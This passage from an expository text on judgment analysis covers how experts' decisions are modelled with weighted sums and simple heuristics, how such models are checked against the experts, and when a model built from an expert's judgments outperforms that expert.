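The gains are small because a weighted sum captures most of the relationship, even when the true rule is nonlinear, as long as a higher score on each cue always points in the same direction whatever the other cues are. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan explained this in 1974. Ganzach accepts their argument but adds that a small improvement can be valuable when a model is used to make decisions about a large population, and that a nonlinear pattern may reveal something about causes. In these data, scatter explained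 roughly 2 to 3 extra percentage points of the variance in diagnoses. That gain is useful to a clinic with thousands of records, but a researcher with 40 judgments from one clinician would have almost no chance of detecting it.

### Short checklists in court and in the surgery

Some researchers propose that busy professionals use a simpler rule than a weighted sum. Mandeep Dhami tested this on English magistrates, who decide whether to release a defendant unconditionally, release them with conditions or hold them in custody when a case is adjourned. The rule she tested, the matching heuristic, works as follows:

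1. Take the cue whose critical value most reliably went with a punitive decision in past cases, such as a prosecutor's request to refuse bail.
2. If the defendant has that critical value, predict a punitive decision and stop.
3. Otherwise, go on to the next cue. If none of the first K cues has its critical value, predict unconditional bail.

The researcher chooses K, the maximum number of cues, to fit the past decisions as well as possible.

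Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, compared the matching heuristic with two weighted sums, one that weighted the cues differently and one that weighted them equally. She studied individual magistrates' decisions on hypothetical cases and benches' decisions on real cases in two courts. The heuristic described and predicted the decisions better than either sum. According to the fitted heuristic, the magistrates based their decisions on a single cue. Some of the cues that influenced them were legally irrelevant to bail, and the magistrates did not report relying on those.

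*Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* reports that in both courts, the short rule predicted magistrates' decisions better than a model that weighed all the relevant information. The police, prosecution and bench decisions that the rule relied on were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. If that is right, those decisions did not give the magistrates a secondhand summary of the facts.

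The evidence for the heuristic as a description of how magistrates think is weaker. With yes-or-no cues, the heuristic makes the same predictions as a weighted sum that gives the defendant one point for each of the K cues that has its critical value, ignores the other cues, and predicts punishment for anyone with at least one point. The order of the cues affects how many a magistrate has to read, but not the decision. So the comparison could show only that the heuristic predicted better than the particular sums Dhami tried, not that it predicted better than every weighted sum.

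Dhami's way of choosing the weights also put the weighted sum at a disadvantage. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) explain in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* that Dhami set each cue's weight to the proportion of defendants with its critical value who received a punitive decision. This method gives substantial weights to useless cues. In Leiser and Schatzberg's own data on Israeli traffic courts, one judge severely punished 73 per cent of defendants who had committed especially serious offences and 51 per cent of the sex that fared worse. About half of all defendants were severely punished, so sex barely predicted the punishment, yet it would get a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.73 for a serious offence. A regression would give sex a weight close to zero.

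*Bailing and jailing the unknown way* (Bröder, 2002) applied the procedure from an earlier paper by Dhami and Ayton to simulated data and found that it did not support valid conclusions about which rule people use. One of Bröder's objections was that the number of cues could vary for the matching heuristic, whereas the weighted sum had to use them all.

Leiser and Schatzberg tried to compare the heuristic and the weighted sum fairly. They collected 639 case files from two judges and combined each defendant's fine, licence suspension and prison term into one measure, which they split at the median into severe and lenient. They fitted each model to a random half of the cases and tested it on the other half, and did this 50 times. When they set up the heuristic as Dhami had but gave the cues better weights in the sum, the sum predicted significantly better. When they also improved the heuristic,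 the two predicted about equally well. The heuristic used fewer than two cues on average, and the weighted sum used between six and nine.

The tie is not very impressive, because neither model predicted well. The better versions of the heuristic were right in about 61 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The measure of punishment gave fines, suspensions and prison equal weight. The judges probably didn't see them as equal, which may have limited how well either model could predict.

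Studies of doctors' prescribing provide similar evidence. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues captured doctors' policies for prescribing lipid-lowering drugs by having them rate 130 imaginary patients described by 13 cues, including cholesterol and other risk factors for heart disease. Dhami and Clare Harries later used the matching heuristic to predict whether general practitioners would prescribe such a drug, and it correctly predicted 75 per cent of their decisions on average. How good that is depends on how often the doctors prescribed, because always predicting a prescription would be right 70 per cent of the time for a doctor who prescribes to 70 per cent of patients.

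Dhami and Harries also recorded which facts the doctors looked up. As the heuristic implies, the doctors stopped before they had seen everything, and they looked up facts in an order reasonably close to the heuristic's. But they consulted significantly more facts than the heuristic needed to predict their decisions. They may have given the extra facts no weight, or used them in a way that rarely changed the outcome. Records of what an expert reads can help distinguish between some rules that predict the same decisions.

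### Five weights and ten interactions

Five cues form ten pairs, so adding all the pairwise interactions to a weighted sum raises the number of coefficients from 6 to 16. With 20 decisions, the researcher then has only four spare ones to estimate the scatter, instead of 14. If the cues are uncorrelated and the model's fit is 0.80 in both cases, the standard error of each standardized weight rises from 0.16 to 0.30, and the 95% margin from ±0.34 to ±0.83. The researcher would lose most of the information about the main weights and learn almost nothing about the interactions.

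With more decisions, the extra coefficients do less harm to the main weights, but the interactions remain hard to find because they are small. The six significant interactions for Broker A each explained just over 1 per cent of the variance, equivalent to a standardized weight of about 0.11. At a fit of 0.80, estimating each interaction to within ±0.10 takes about 155 decisions. If the expert uses no interactions, testing all ten at the 5 per cent level still has about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. It is better to choose one or two interactions beforehand, based on what the expert says, and test only those.

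A strict cutoff is hard to detect in ordinary cases for a different reason: it mostly selects the same applicants as a weighted sum. Suppose one officer admits applicants who are above average on both the test and grades, and another admits the same number by adding the two scores. If the cues are uncorrelated and normally distributed, the officers disagree about one applicant in eight. If the cues correlate 0.9, they disagree about one in 23, so a set of 40 ordinary applicants would include, on average, fewer than two on whom the rules disagree. An officer who gives the wrong answer one time in ten would make about four mistakes in the same set, which could hide the difference between the rules.

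The number of decisions therefore limits what researchers can conclude when they compare models of one person. In *Simply criminal*, Snook, Dhami and Kavanagh (2011) compared the matching heuristic with a weighted sum for 40 burglars, each of whom looked at 20 photographs of homes and judged whether anyone was in. With 20 decisions, a model that correctly predicts just one more than its rival leads by five percentage points. Pooling the 800 decisions could show which model predicts better on average, but it would not identify the rule that any one burglar was using.

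With few decisions, it usually makes sense to start with a weighted sum, because it can approximate many rules and has few coefficients to estimate. The researcher can then test for a cutoff by adding a few applicants like C, whom the fitted sum clearly admits but who are very weak on one cue. If the officer were following the sum and made a mistake one time in ten, the chance of rejecting four such applicants in a row would be one in 10,000. Four of these cases can therefore tell the researcher more about a cutoff than dozens of ordinary ones, provided that the other decisions have determined the weights well enough to be sure that the sum would admit these applicants.

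### When the rule matters to the person judged

The choice between two models can matter even when they agree on 96 per cent of applicants, because the other 4 per cent are people like C, with an unusual combination of strengths and weaknesses. If a weighted sum replaces an officer who insists on minimum grades, it will admit applicants whom the officer would never have accepted. A model with cutoffs will turn away applicants with one weakness that the officer would have overlooked, if the officer trades one cue off against another.

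Replacing a cutoff with a weight is most serious when the cutoff is there for safety. A doctor may refuse to prescribe a drug to anyone with a certain allergy, however severe the symptoms. A weighted sum would give the allergy a large negative weight, but a patient with sufficiently severe symptoms could still score high enough for the model to recommend the drug. Few patients in an ordinary sample have both the allergy and such severe symptoms, so this error would barely reduce the model's overall fit. The remedy is to apply the cutoff first and use the weighted sum only for the patients who pass it.

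Cutoffs also occur in official guidance. *Using CART to identify prescribing patterns for cardiovascular disease* notes that many clinical guidelines are hierarchical and nonlinear, and uses decision trees to look for cutoffs in the prescribing records of Australian general practitioners. That approach needs far more decisions than one doctor could make in an hour, but a researcher can take the cutoffs to test from the guideline.

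If a court used a weighted sum, a defendant's strong local ties could outweigh a prosecutor's request for custody, but if it used the matching heuristic and the request was enough to settle the case, it would ignore everything else about the defendant. A lawyer who knew that a court used the matching heuristic would do better to persuade the prosecutor not to request custody than to tell the bench about the defendant's job and family.

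Leaving out an interaction can also misrepresent who is treated harshly. One of the two traffic judges severely punished 89 per cent of Arab defendants who did not appear in court and 46 per cent of those who did. For Jewish defendants, the figures were 49 and 45 per cent. The group of absent Arab defendants contained only about 28 people. A weighted sum fitted to these figures would predict severe punishment for about 71 per cent of the absent Arab defendants and 58 per cent of those who appeared. It would understate the judge's severity towards the absent group and imply a bias against Arab defendants who appeared, for which these figures give hardly any evidence. If the court replaced the judge with this model, Arab defendants who appeared would be punished severely more often than they were by the judge.

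## Checking the captured policy against the expert

The weights of the traffic judge's model would not have shown that it was too harsh on some defendants. To find errors like this, a researcher has to go back to the expert. The usual checks are to predict decisions not used to fit the model, repeat some cases, compare the fitted weights with the ones the expert states, show the expert the result, and test again later.

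### Predicting decisions left out of the fitting

A regression predicts the decisions it was fitted to better than new ones, so a researcher can check it on decisions held back from the fitting, but this works badly with small sets. If the researcher holds back 10 of the bail judge's 40 cases and the model's predictions for them correlate 0.80 with the judge's answers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.95.

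With so few cases, leaving out one case at a time works better. The researcher fits the model to 39 cases, predicts the fortieth, and repeats this for every case. Ordinary regression doesn't require refitting, because the error for a left-out case equals its ordinary error divided by 1 − h, where h is the case's leverage, a measure of how unusual its cues are. With 40 cases and five cues, leverage averages 6/40, or 0.15, so errors on unseen cases are typically about 18 per cent larger than the regression output suggests. If a case appears twice, the researcher has to leave out both copies together.

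The result should be compared with a ceiling and a floor. The expert's inconsistency sets the ceiling. If the expert's answers to repeated cases correlate 0.85, even a perfect model of the expert's policy would correlate only 0.92 (the square root of 0.85) with a fresh set of answers. The floor could be a model with equal weights or a model of a colleague's policy. If one of those predicts the left-out cases as well as the expert's model does, the test supports the model's predictions but not its weights.

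### Separating noise from a rule the model misses

If the consistency (Rs) is 0.80, the weighted sum leaves 36 per cent of the variance in the expert's judgments unexplained. Having the expert judge the same cases again shows how much of that is random error and how much comes from a rule that the expert applies consistently but the model misses. Repeated cases made it possible to separate the two for Hoffman's two judges.

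Each rating can be treated as a stable part, which the expert would give again, plus an error that is different every time. Two ratings of the same case share only the stable part, so the correlation between them, unsquared, equals the stable part's share of the variance. Rs must be squared to give a share of the variance, because only one of the two variables it correlates, the expert's ratings, contains random error. The table splits up the variance for two experts with the same Rs.

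| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between repeated ratings | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Rs | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Linear policy (Rs²) | 64% | 64% |
| Repeatable but unmodelled (repeat correlation − Rs²) | 21% | 2% |
| Noise (1 − repeat correlation) | 15% | 34% |

For Expert A, the researcher should look for a missing cue, a cutoff or an interaction. The repeated cases that the model got wrong in the same direction both times are a good place to start. For Expert B, there is almost nothing left to find, and a more elaborate model would mostly fit noise.

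Ten repeats are too few to make this split precisely. A repeat correlation of 0.85 from 10 cases is compatible with true values from 0.47 to 0.96, so noise could account for anywhere from 4 to 53 per cent of the variance. With 40 repeats, the range for the correlation narrows to 0.73 to 0.92. Ten repeats can therefore reveal a very erratic expert, but to distinguish an unmodelled share of 21 per cent from noise of 15 per cent, the researcher would need to repeat the whole set, probably in a second session. Rs² also needs correcting for overfitting. With 40 cases and five cues, the correction lowers it from 64 per cent to about 59 and raises the unmodelled share from 21 to 26.

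*Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries's 1995 thesis on British general practitioners, reports that when experts judge the same cases twice, the correlation between their two sets of judgments typically averages around 0.7, though in one study it ranged from 0.19 to 0.93 between individuals. Harries had doctors rate 130 imaginary patients, as in the prescribing study by Evans, Harries and colleagues, and then rate 30 of them again. Doctors whose ratings the weighted sum fitted poorly tended to be less consistent. The correlation between fit and consistency was 0.40 for lipid-lowering drugs and 0.73 for migraine drugs. No doctor combined good consistency with a poor fit, a pattern that would have suggested a rule the weighted sum missed.

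Consistency depended on the task as well as the doctor, since doctors who were more consistent about lipid-lowering drugs were no more consistent about migraine. It also depended on when in the session they judged the cases. The 30 repeated cases were the first 30 the doctors had judged, when they seem to have still been getting used to the task. When Harries left those cases out, the variance explained in the lipid task rose from 42 to 49 per cent. Repeating the opening cases therefore exaggerates an expert's noise, so later cases are better ones to repeat. Repeating only a few memorable cases understates the noise, because the expert may recall the earlier answers.

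Fit and consistency are both unreliable measures when an expert's answers hardly vary. One doctor never rated the chance of prescribing a lipid-lowering drug above 35 out of 100. That doctor scored low on both measures, but may have been steadily following a policy of not prescribing.

### One doctor with two policies

A model can also fail a check because the expert was answering a different question. For *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues (2018) sent 28 Irish general practitioners a booklet about "James", a 45-year-old factory worker with long-standing back pain. His history stayed the same, but each of 34 pages gave a different set of scores for his mobility, self-esteem, sleep, motivation and current pain. On every page, the doctors rated the case's current severity and the risk of future disability, both on a scale from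 1 to 6.

The weighted sum explained an average of 78 per cent of the variance in the severity ratings and 71 per cent in the disability ratings. The table shows which cue had the largest weight.

| Cue with the largest weight | Doctors, current severity | Doctors, future disability |
|---|---|---|
| Current pain | 50% | 14% |
| Mobility | 36% | 14% |
| Self-esteem | 7% | 18% |
| Sleep | 7% | 14% |
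| Motivation | 0% | 39% |

In one doctor's severity ratings, pain had 98 per cent of the total weight. In the same doctor's disability ratings, pain had 22 per cent and sleep had 43. With 34 cases, some of the differences for any one doctor will be sampling error, but across the group the shift from pain and mobility to motivation was far too regular to be chance. A researcher who fitted a model to the severity ratings and tested it on decisions about who needed help to avoid disability would wrongly conclude that the model was bad or the doctor erratic. A vague question such as "How serious is this case?" could be even worse, because the doctor might rate severity in some cases and disability in others.

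Dwyer and colleagues conclude that the doctors were less consistent about future disability, but acknowledge that a lower R² could come from random error or from some other systematic influence. They can't tell which from their data, because no case appeared twice. The doctors may have been guessing, or they may have had steady theories about disability that a weighted sum of these five cues couldn't express. They also disagreed more with each other about disability. Nine relied mainly on mobility and pain, and the other 19 on motivation, self-esteem and sleep, but each doctor could still have been consistent.

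### Comparing fitted weights with stated ones

The most common way to check the weights with the expert is to have them divide 100 points among the cues after judging the cases. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971 and found that people overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate the few that matter most. In one study from that period, 98 per cent of 131 students reported using all four cues, but the regressions detected all four for only 26 per cent. Each student had judged 175 cases, so any weight the regressions missed must have been small.

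Harries found the same thing in doctors. On average, about four of the 13 cues detectably influenced a doctor's prescribing, but the doctors claimed to use many more. For lipid-lowering drugs, they rated a family history of heart disease about 70 per cent as important as the patient's cholesterol level. In the fitted models, its average weight was about 16 per cent of cholesterol's. A weighted sum using the doctors' stated weights explained 21 per cent of the variance in their ratings, compared with 42 per cent using the fitted weights. The fitted weights have an advantage because they were fitted to these same ratings, but correcting for that only lowers the 42 per cent to about 35.

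The doctors had some insight into their policies, since their stated and fitted weights correlated around 0.65 to 0.7 on the two main tasks. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) reports a later experiment in which thirty doctors had to uncover each fact on a computer screen before they could read it. Their stated weights matched the facts they chose to look at, but not the facts that influenced their judgments. This suggests that stated weights measure what doctors look at. So when a doctor insists that family history matters and the model gives it almost no weight, the doctor may well be correctly remembering that they checked it every time.

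A mismatch between the captured policy and the expert's stated policy is not always the expert's fault. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare a policy inferred from judgments with the judge's own description of it, and either can be wrong. Suppose an expert has weights of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1 and states them perfectly. After 20 decisions, the fitted weights would typically correlate only about 0.8 with the stated ones because of sampling error.

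The elicitation has its own problems. An expert who rejects anyone below a cutoff can't express that rule by dividing up 100 points. A doctor asked how important blood pressure is may answer about patients in general, but the regression weight depends on how much blood pressure varied in this set of cases. People are also poor at putting numbers on correlations, even ones that don't involve their own behaviour. Harries mentions an experiment in which people explained their policies well enough for others to reproduce their judgments, which suggests that some of the knowledge is lost when people have to turn it into points.

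It is less clear how much the method of obtaining stated weights matters. In 1975, Cook and Stewart compared seven methods, including dividing points among the cues, rating each cue and comparing cues in pairs. With seven cues, the stated weights explained 49 to 58 per cent of the variance whichever method they used, compared with 67 to 76 per cent for fitted weights. With three cues, the gap was much smaller. Harries also tested and rejected the idea that doctors only seem to lack insight because their real policies are nonlinear.

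*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found different results depending on how the same people were asked which features mattered. Participants chose between kidney patients in up to five sessions, and those who completed all five then scored and ranked the patients' features. With the scores, the gap between stated importance and the importance fitted to their choices was largest for people whose answers were most stable, apparently because they relied on very few features but still gave some importance to others. With the rankings, the gap did not differ significantly between people with stable and unstable answers.

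The safest way to resolve a disagreement between the expert and the model is to have the expert judge more cases. If a doctor says that family history matters but the model gives it no weight, the researcher can have the doctor rate several pairs of patients who differ only in family history, with the two patients in each pair shown well apart. If the ratings within each pair are the same, the doctor isn't using family history, at least for patients like these.

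An expert's explanation can also show that a weight that looks like an error reflects a deliberate policy. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, yet 11 of the 33 doctors in Harries's study were less likely to prescribe lipid-lowering drugs to smokers. Some explained that they withheld the drug to persuade the patient to quit smoking. Requiring the weight on smoking to be positive would have hidden this policy.

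### Showing the expert the result

People may be able to recognize a policy that they can't describe. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, had about 77 students judge 100 possible roommates, described by six or twelve cues. The students' stated weights agreed only moderately with the weights fitted to their judgments, with average correlations from about 0.4 to 0.7, depending on the number of cues and whether the cues were correlated. But when the students looked through everyone's fitted weights, far more of them picked out their own than expected by chance. Reilly and Doherty took this as evidence that people have more insight than their stated weights suggest.

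Harries repeated the test with doctors, on average ten months after they had judged the cases. Each doctor saw bar charts of different doctors' weights and picked three that might be their own. A doctor who guessed would include the right chart a quarter of the time.

| Task | Picked own fitted policy | Picked own stated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lipid-lowering drugs | 17 of 30 (57%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
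| Migraine drugs | 12 of 30 (40%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |

The doctors were not very good at recognizing their own policies, and did about as well with the ones the regressions had produced as with the ones they had stated themselves. Only seven put their own fitted policy first for lipid-lowering drugs, though two or three would have done so by guessing. The doctors who recognized their fitted policies had not stated their weights significantly more accurately than the rest.

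Harries also points out that a doctor could pick out their own policy without any hidden insight. Someone who remembers roughly what they said about their priorities can look for the chart that resembles it most, which will often be their own. The test also depends on how similar the other policies are. The doctors' migraine policies were more alike than their lipid policies, which may be why they found their own harder to pick out for migraine, even though they had described their migraine policies slightly better.

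Recognition is therefore a weak test of the model. Asking "Is this you?" is weaker still, because a polite expert will probably agree with any sensible set of weights. A researcher could ask the expert to pick out the fitted policy from among those of several colleagues, as Harries did. It may be more useful to turn the weights into concrete tradeoffs, such as "Your answers imply that one step of pain counts as much as 20 minutes of stiffness", and to review the cases where the model and the expert disagree most. On a second look, the expert may name a fact that the model lacks or admit to a slip.

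The researcher should finish collecting decisions before showing experts their weights. Afterwards, experts may start to follow the weights, or decide differently to correct one they dislike, and their later decisions will no longer be an independent check on the model.

### Testing again after days or weeks

Repeating cases within a single session doesn't show whether the expert's policy lasts beyond that day. Suppose the bail judge's ratings of the same cases correlate 0.85 within a session but 0.70 a month apart. Then 15 per cent of the variance is moment-to-moment noise, another 15 per cent is stable within a session but changes over the month, and 70 per cent is stable over the month.

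The most detailed evidence on how consistently people repeat their own choices comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). It reports two studies in which participants repeatedly chose between two kidney patients, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which were the same each time. In the larger study, 52 participants answered at least half the questions. They gave their usual answer more than 99 per cent of the time when nearly everyone agreed about a pair, but 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the three controversial pairs, and only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

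Two randomly chosen answers from the same person to the same controversial pair disagree about one time in five, which is more often than those figures suggest. A single survey would have recorded only the answer the person gave that day. This inconsistency also limits how well any model can predict a person's answers. If someone gives their usual answer to a pair 86 per cent of the time, no model can be expected to predict more than 86 per cent of their answers to that pair.

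These changes don't show that anyone's values shifted. Answers were least stable when the person's own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as a fixed policy with random scatter would produce. If the difference in scores is 1.1 times the standard deviation of the scatter, the person will give the less usual answer about 14 per cent of the time without any change of mind. Carelessness doesn't explain the changes well either. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, and when a window asked them to confirm, they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. Some may have been indifferent between the two patients, in which case either answer fits their policy, though Boerstler and colleagues add that the patients themselves would not be indifferent.

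Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Logistic models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 83 per cent of pairs, only slightly more than the 78 per cent for models of two different people. More than half of the disagreement between one person's models could arise even if the person's policy never changed, because each model was fitted to just 60 answers. When the researchers generated answers to the same questions from a fixed rule, applied without error, the models for different sessions agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs.

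In the larger follow-up by Keswani and colleagues, 404 people completed three to five sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation with time was weak (−0.12). A personal model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for the 147 who were stable in both. In the unstable group, the model's errors also tended to increase as time passed. At least in that group, something besides random error was probably changing, and a model fitted once would have gone out of date within days.

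### Error, learning or a changed value

How a researcher should treat a changed answer depends on why it changed. Random errors go in both directions, occur within and between sessions, and are most common in close cases. Pooling all the answers averages them out. If the expert is learning, the later answers are better evidence of the policy. Learning should move the answers in one direction until they settle, but a change in values can produce exactly the same pattern.

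Suppose a doctor used to count heavy drinking against patients who needed a kidney, but has stopped. She may have read that past drinking predicts the success of a transplant less well than she thought, or she may have decided that nobody should lose a kidney because of old habits. Her weight for drinking falls to zero either way, so the reason doesn't affect predictions of her next decision, but it matters if a hospital wants to use a model of her judgments. If she changed her mind about the facts, her earlier decisions rested on a mistake, and colleagues who share her aims should make the same correction. If she changed her values, her earlier decisions were right by the standards she held then, and colleagues can know everything she knows and still disagree.

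Keswani and colleagues found that people with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. These people may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have grown tired of reading eight facts about each patient. A model should reflect the first kind of change but not the second. Choices alone can't distinguish the two, so the researcher could ask the expert to explain a few of the later ones. An expert whose view has settled should be able to say why the neglected facts don't matter, while one who was tired may look at them again and choose differently.

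## When a model built from few decisions is more accurate than its expert

The random variation in an expert's answers doesn't help predict anything, so removing it should make the expert's judgments more accurate. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether this is possible without any record of outcomes. One of his examples is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. Suppose the ratings correlate 0.40 with whether callers later attempt suicide. If the psychologist's policy is a weighted sum with a consistency of 0.80, and everything else in the ratings is random error, a model built from the ratings alone would reach a correlation of 0.50, because 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50.

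### The replacement gain

In the lens model equation, the expert's accuracy is G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²). A model that applies the same weights with perfect consistency has an accuracy of G·Re. The difference between the two is the replacement gain:

G·Re·(1−Rs) − C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The first term is the accuracy the expert loses by departing from the weighted sum, and the second is the accuracy the expert gains from valid knowledge that the sum leaves out. If the departures are purely random error, C is zero and the model is more accurate than its expert, as long as the expert's weights have some validity. For the expert in the earlier example (G = 0.9, Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.8, C = 0.1), the first term is 0.126 and the second is 0.043, so the model is more accurate by 0.083.

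Rearranging the terms shows when the model wins:

C·√(1−Re²) < G·Re·√((1−Rs)/(1+Rs))

The last square root is 0.50 when consistency is 0.6, 0.33 when it is 0.8 and 0.23 when it is 0.9. So the better a weighted sum fits an expert, the less extra knowledge the expert needs to beat the model, although the difference between expert and model also becomes very small. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) concluded that the model is slightly more accurate than the expert under almost any realistic conditions.

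This can be true even when the correct rule is not a weighted sum. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to estimate the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness. The experimenters calculated the true value by multiplying the cues in pairs and adding the products. People's estimates correlated 0.84 with the true values, and weighted sums fitted to those estimates correlated 0.89. Adding the three cues with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.97, so √(1−Re²) was at most about 0.24. A weighted sum could therefore capture nearly all of the true value, and the fitted models gained more from being consistent than they lost by leaving out the rest.

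The gain depends on using the model's best prediction for each case. Adding random scatter until the predictions varied as much as the expert's judgments would lower the model's accuracy to G·Re·Rs. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for AI models that learn by imitation. Such a model can't outperform the best of its experts if it reproduces their answers in their original proportions, mistakes included. It can if it always gives the most likely answer, even if it learned from only one expert, provided that the expert's mistakes are random.

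Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000. When it nearly always chose its most probable move, it played at a rating of about 1500. A model trained on games between players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. The researchers attribute this to less diverse training data.

### 29 clinicians and 861 patients

Goldberg tested the idea on Meehl's data. In that data, 29 clinicians had rated the MMPI profiles of 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics on an 11-step scale. Meehl had chosen this task because psychologists believed that psychotic and neurotic patients differed in complicated patterns of scores, which a weighted sum should handle badly. Goldberg fitted a regression to each clinician's ratings, with one weight for each of the 11 test scales. He then correlated the ratings and each model's scores with the patients'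 diagnoses.

| | Accuracy of the ratings | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average of the 29 accuracies | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Of the 29 clinicians, 25 were less accurate than their own models. On average, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. With these averages, the first term of the replacement gain is 0.072 and the second is 0.046. So the clinicians' valid knowledge outside the weighted sum cancelled nearly two thirds of what the models gained from consistency.

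These models were tested on the same patients used to fit them, which gave them an advantage. Goldberg therefore also fitted models to part of the data and compared them with the clinicians on the remaining patients. He did this for the full set and for 200 patients from one setting, where the clinicians' ratings were most accurate.

| Patients | Decisions used to fit each model | Average gain on the other patients | Clinicians whose models did better |
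|---|---|---|---|
| All 861 | 430 | 0.03 | 86% |
| All 861 | 215 | 0.02 | 79% |
| All 861 | 86 | 0.02 | 72% |
| 200 from one setting | 66 | 0.04 | 97% |
| 200 from one setting | 50 | 0.02 | 86% |
| 200 from one setting | 33 | 0.01 | 62% |

Most of the models did slightly better than their clinicians even when fitted to only 33 decisions, although each model had 11 weights to estimate. But the percentages somewhat overstate how often a single model would do better. Goldberg divided the 200 patients into six groups of about 33, fitted a model to each group, and averaged the six results for each clinician. A researcher with only 33 decisions has one model, which may be more or less accurate than that average. Its chance of beating the clinician is probably between 50 and 62 per cent.

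The gain also varied between the seven samples, from 0.10 in the model's favour to 0.07 in the clinicians' favour. Some of this variation may be due to whether the staff who made the clinics' diagnoses had seen the MMPI results. In three samples, with 300 patients in all, they had not. The gains there were 0.02, 0.10 and −0.07, and weighted by sample size, the models were 0.02 less accurate than the clinicians. In the three samples where the staff are known to have had the results, with 469 patients, the models were 0.04 more accurate.

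Matching was also much higher in the samples where staff had the test results (0.50 to 0.74) than in the others (0.24 to 0.38). The staff may have read the test much as Meehl's clinicians did. If so, the models succeeded partly by predicting how other clinicians interpret MMPI scores, which is weaker evidence that they could tell which patients were psychotic. Chance could also explain the negative average, which comes almost entirely from one sample of 181 patients. But the clinicians' knowledge outside the weighted sum was also most valuable in that sample (C = 0.19), which fits Ganzach's finding that scatter was a valid sign for these patients too.

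Goldberg explained the gain by arguing that a model separates the clinician's sound policy from the random error around it. Dawes pointed out that this explanation also requires comparing the clinician's weights with weights from elsewhere. He and Bernard Corrigan generated 10,000 sets of random weights for the same patients, fixing only whether each scale should count for or against psychosis. The resulting sums averaged an accuracy of 0.30, compared with 0.31 for the models of the clinicians. Equal weights reached 0.34, which only five of the 29 clinicians exceeded. The models therefore had an advantage mainly because they added up sensible cues in the right direction every time, and the clinicians' views on which scales mattered most contributed very little.

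### Averaging 29 clinicians

Another way to remove random error is to average several experts' judgments of the same case. Goldberg averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient, and the averages had an accuracy of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the typical clinician and 0.31 for the typical model. A model of the averaged ratings was less accurate than the averages themselves, at 0.33.

| | One clinician (average) | Average of all 29 |
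|---|---|---|
| Consistency (Rs) | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Matching (G) | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Unmodelled component (C) | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Lost by departing from the weighted sum | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Gained from knowledge outside it | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Replacement gain | 0.03 | −0.02 |

Averaging the clinicians' ratings had already removed most of the random error, which left less for a model to correct. Averaging also kept any valid patterns the clinicians shared, and these made up a larger share of what remained, so C rose. A model of the averaged ratings discards those patterns.

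Averaging hardly improved matching, probably because many of the clinicians gave the wrong weight to the same scales. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, by contrast, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on statements from 100 simulated experts who made different mistakes. Each expert was right about only 20 per cent of the facts, but the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. They caution that real people often share misconceptions, in which case the most common answer can be wrong.

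The average of two typical clinicians' ratings would have an accuracy of about 0.31, the same as a model of one clinician. This estimate uses a correlation of about 0.63 between clinicians' ratings, which is the correlation needed for the average of 29 clinicians to reach 0.35 when the typical clinician reaches 0.28. But two clinicians would have to rate every new patient, whereas a fitted model takes no more of anyone's time.

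Goldberg suggested modelling the averaged ratings when clinicians' time is scarce. That model's accuracy was 0.33, lower than that of the averaged ratings but higher than the typical clinician's. Modelling only the best clinician would have been better still, but there was no reliable way to identify them without outcomes. The clinicians' consistency, for example, was unrelated to their accuracy.

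### How few decisions are enough

The replacement gain applies to a model with exactly the expert's weights. A model fitted to a few decisions has errors in its weights, which reduce its accuracy. How many decisions does it take before these errors reduce accuracy less than the expert's inconsistency does?

Suppose the expert's policy is a weighted sum and the rest of each judgment is random error. If the judgments have a variance of 1, the policy accounts for Rs² of it and random error for 1 − Rs². The model's score for a new case is the policy's score plus an error caused by mistakes in the estimated weights. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) prove in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* that, for a regression with k normally distributed cues and n decisions, the variance of this second error averages k/(n − k − 1) times the variance of the random error. If the regression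 also estimates a constant, the divisor becomes n − k − 2.

The model's scores therefore have a variance of about Rs² + k(1−Rs²)/(n−k−2), of which Rs² comes from the policy. The square root of the policy's share is the model's fidelity (its correlation with the expert's true policy):

fidelity ≈ Rs / √(Rs² + k(1−Rs²)/(n−k−2))

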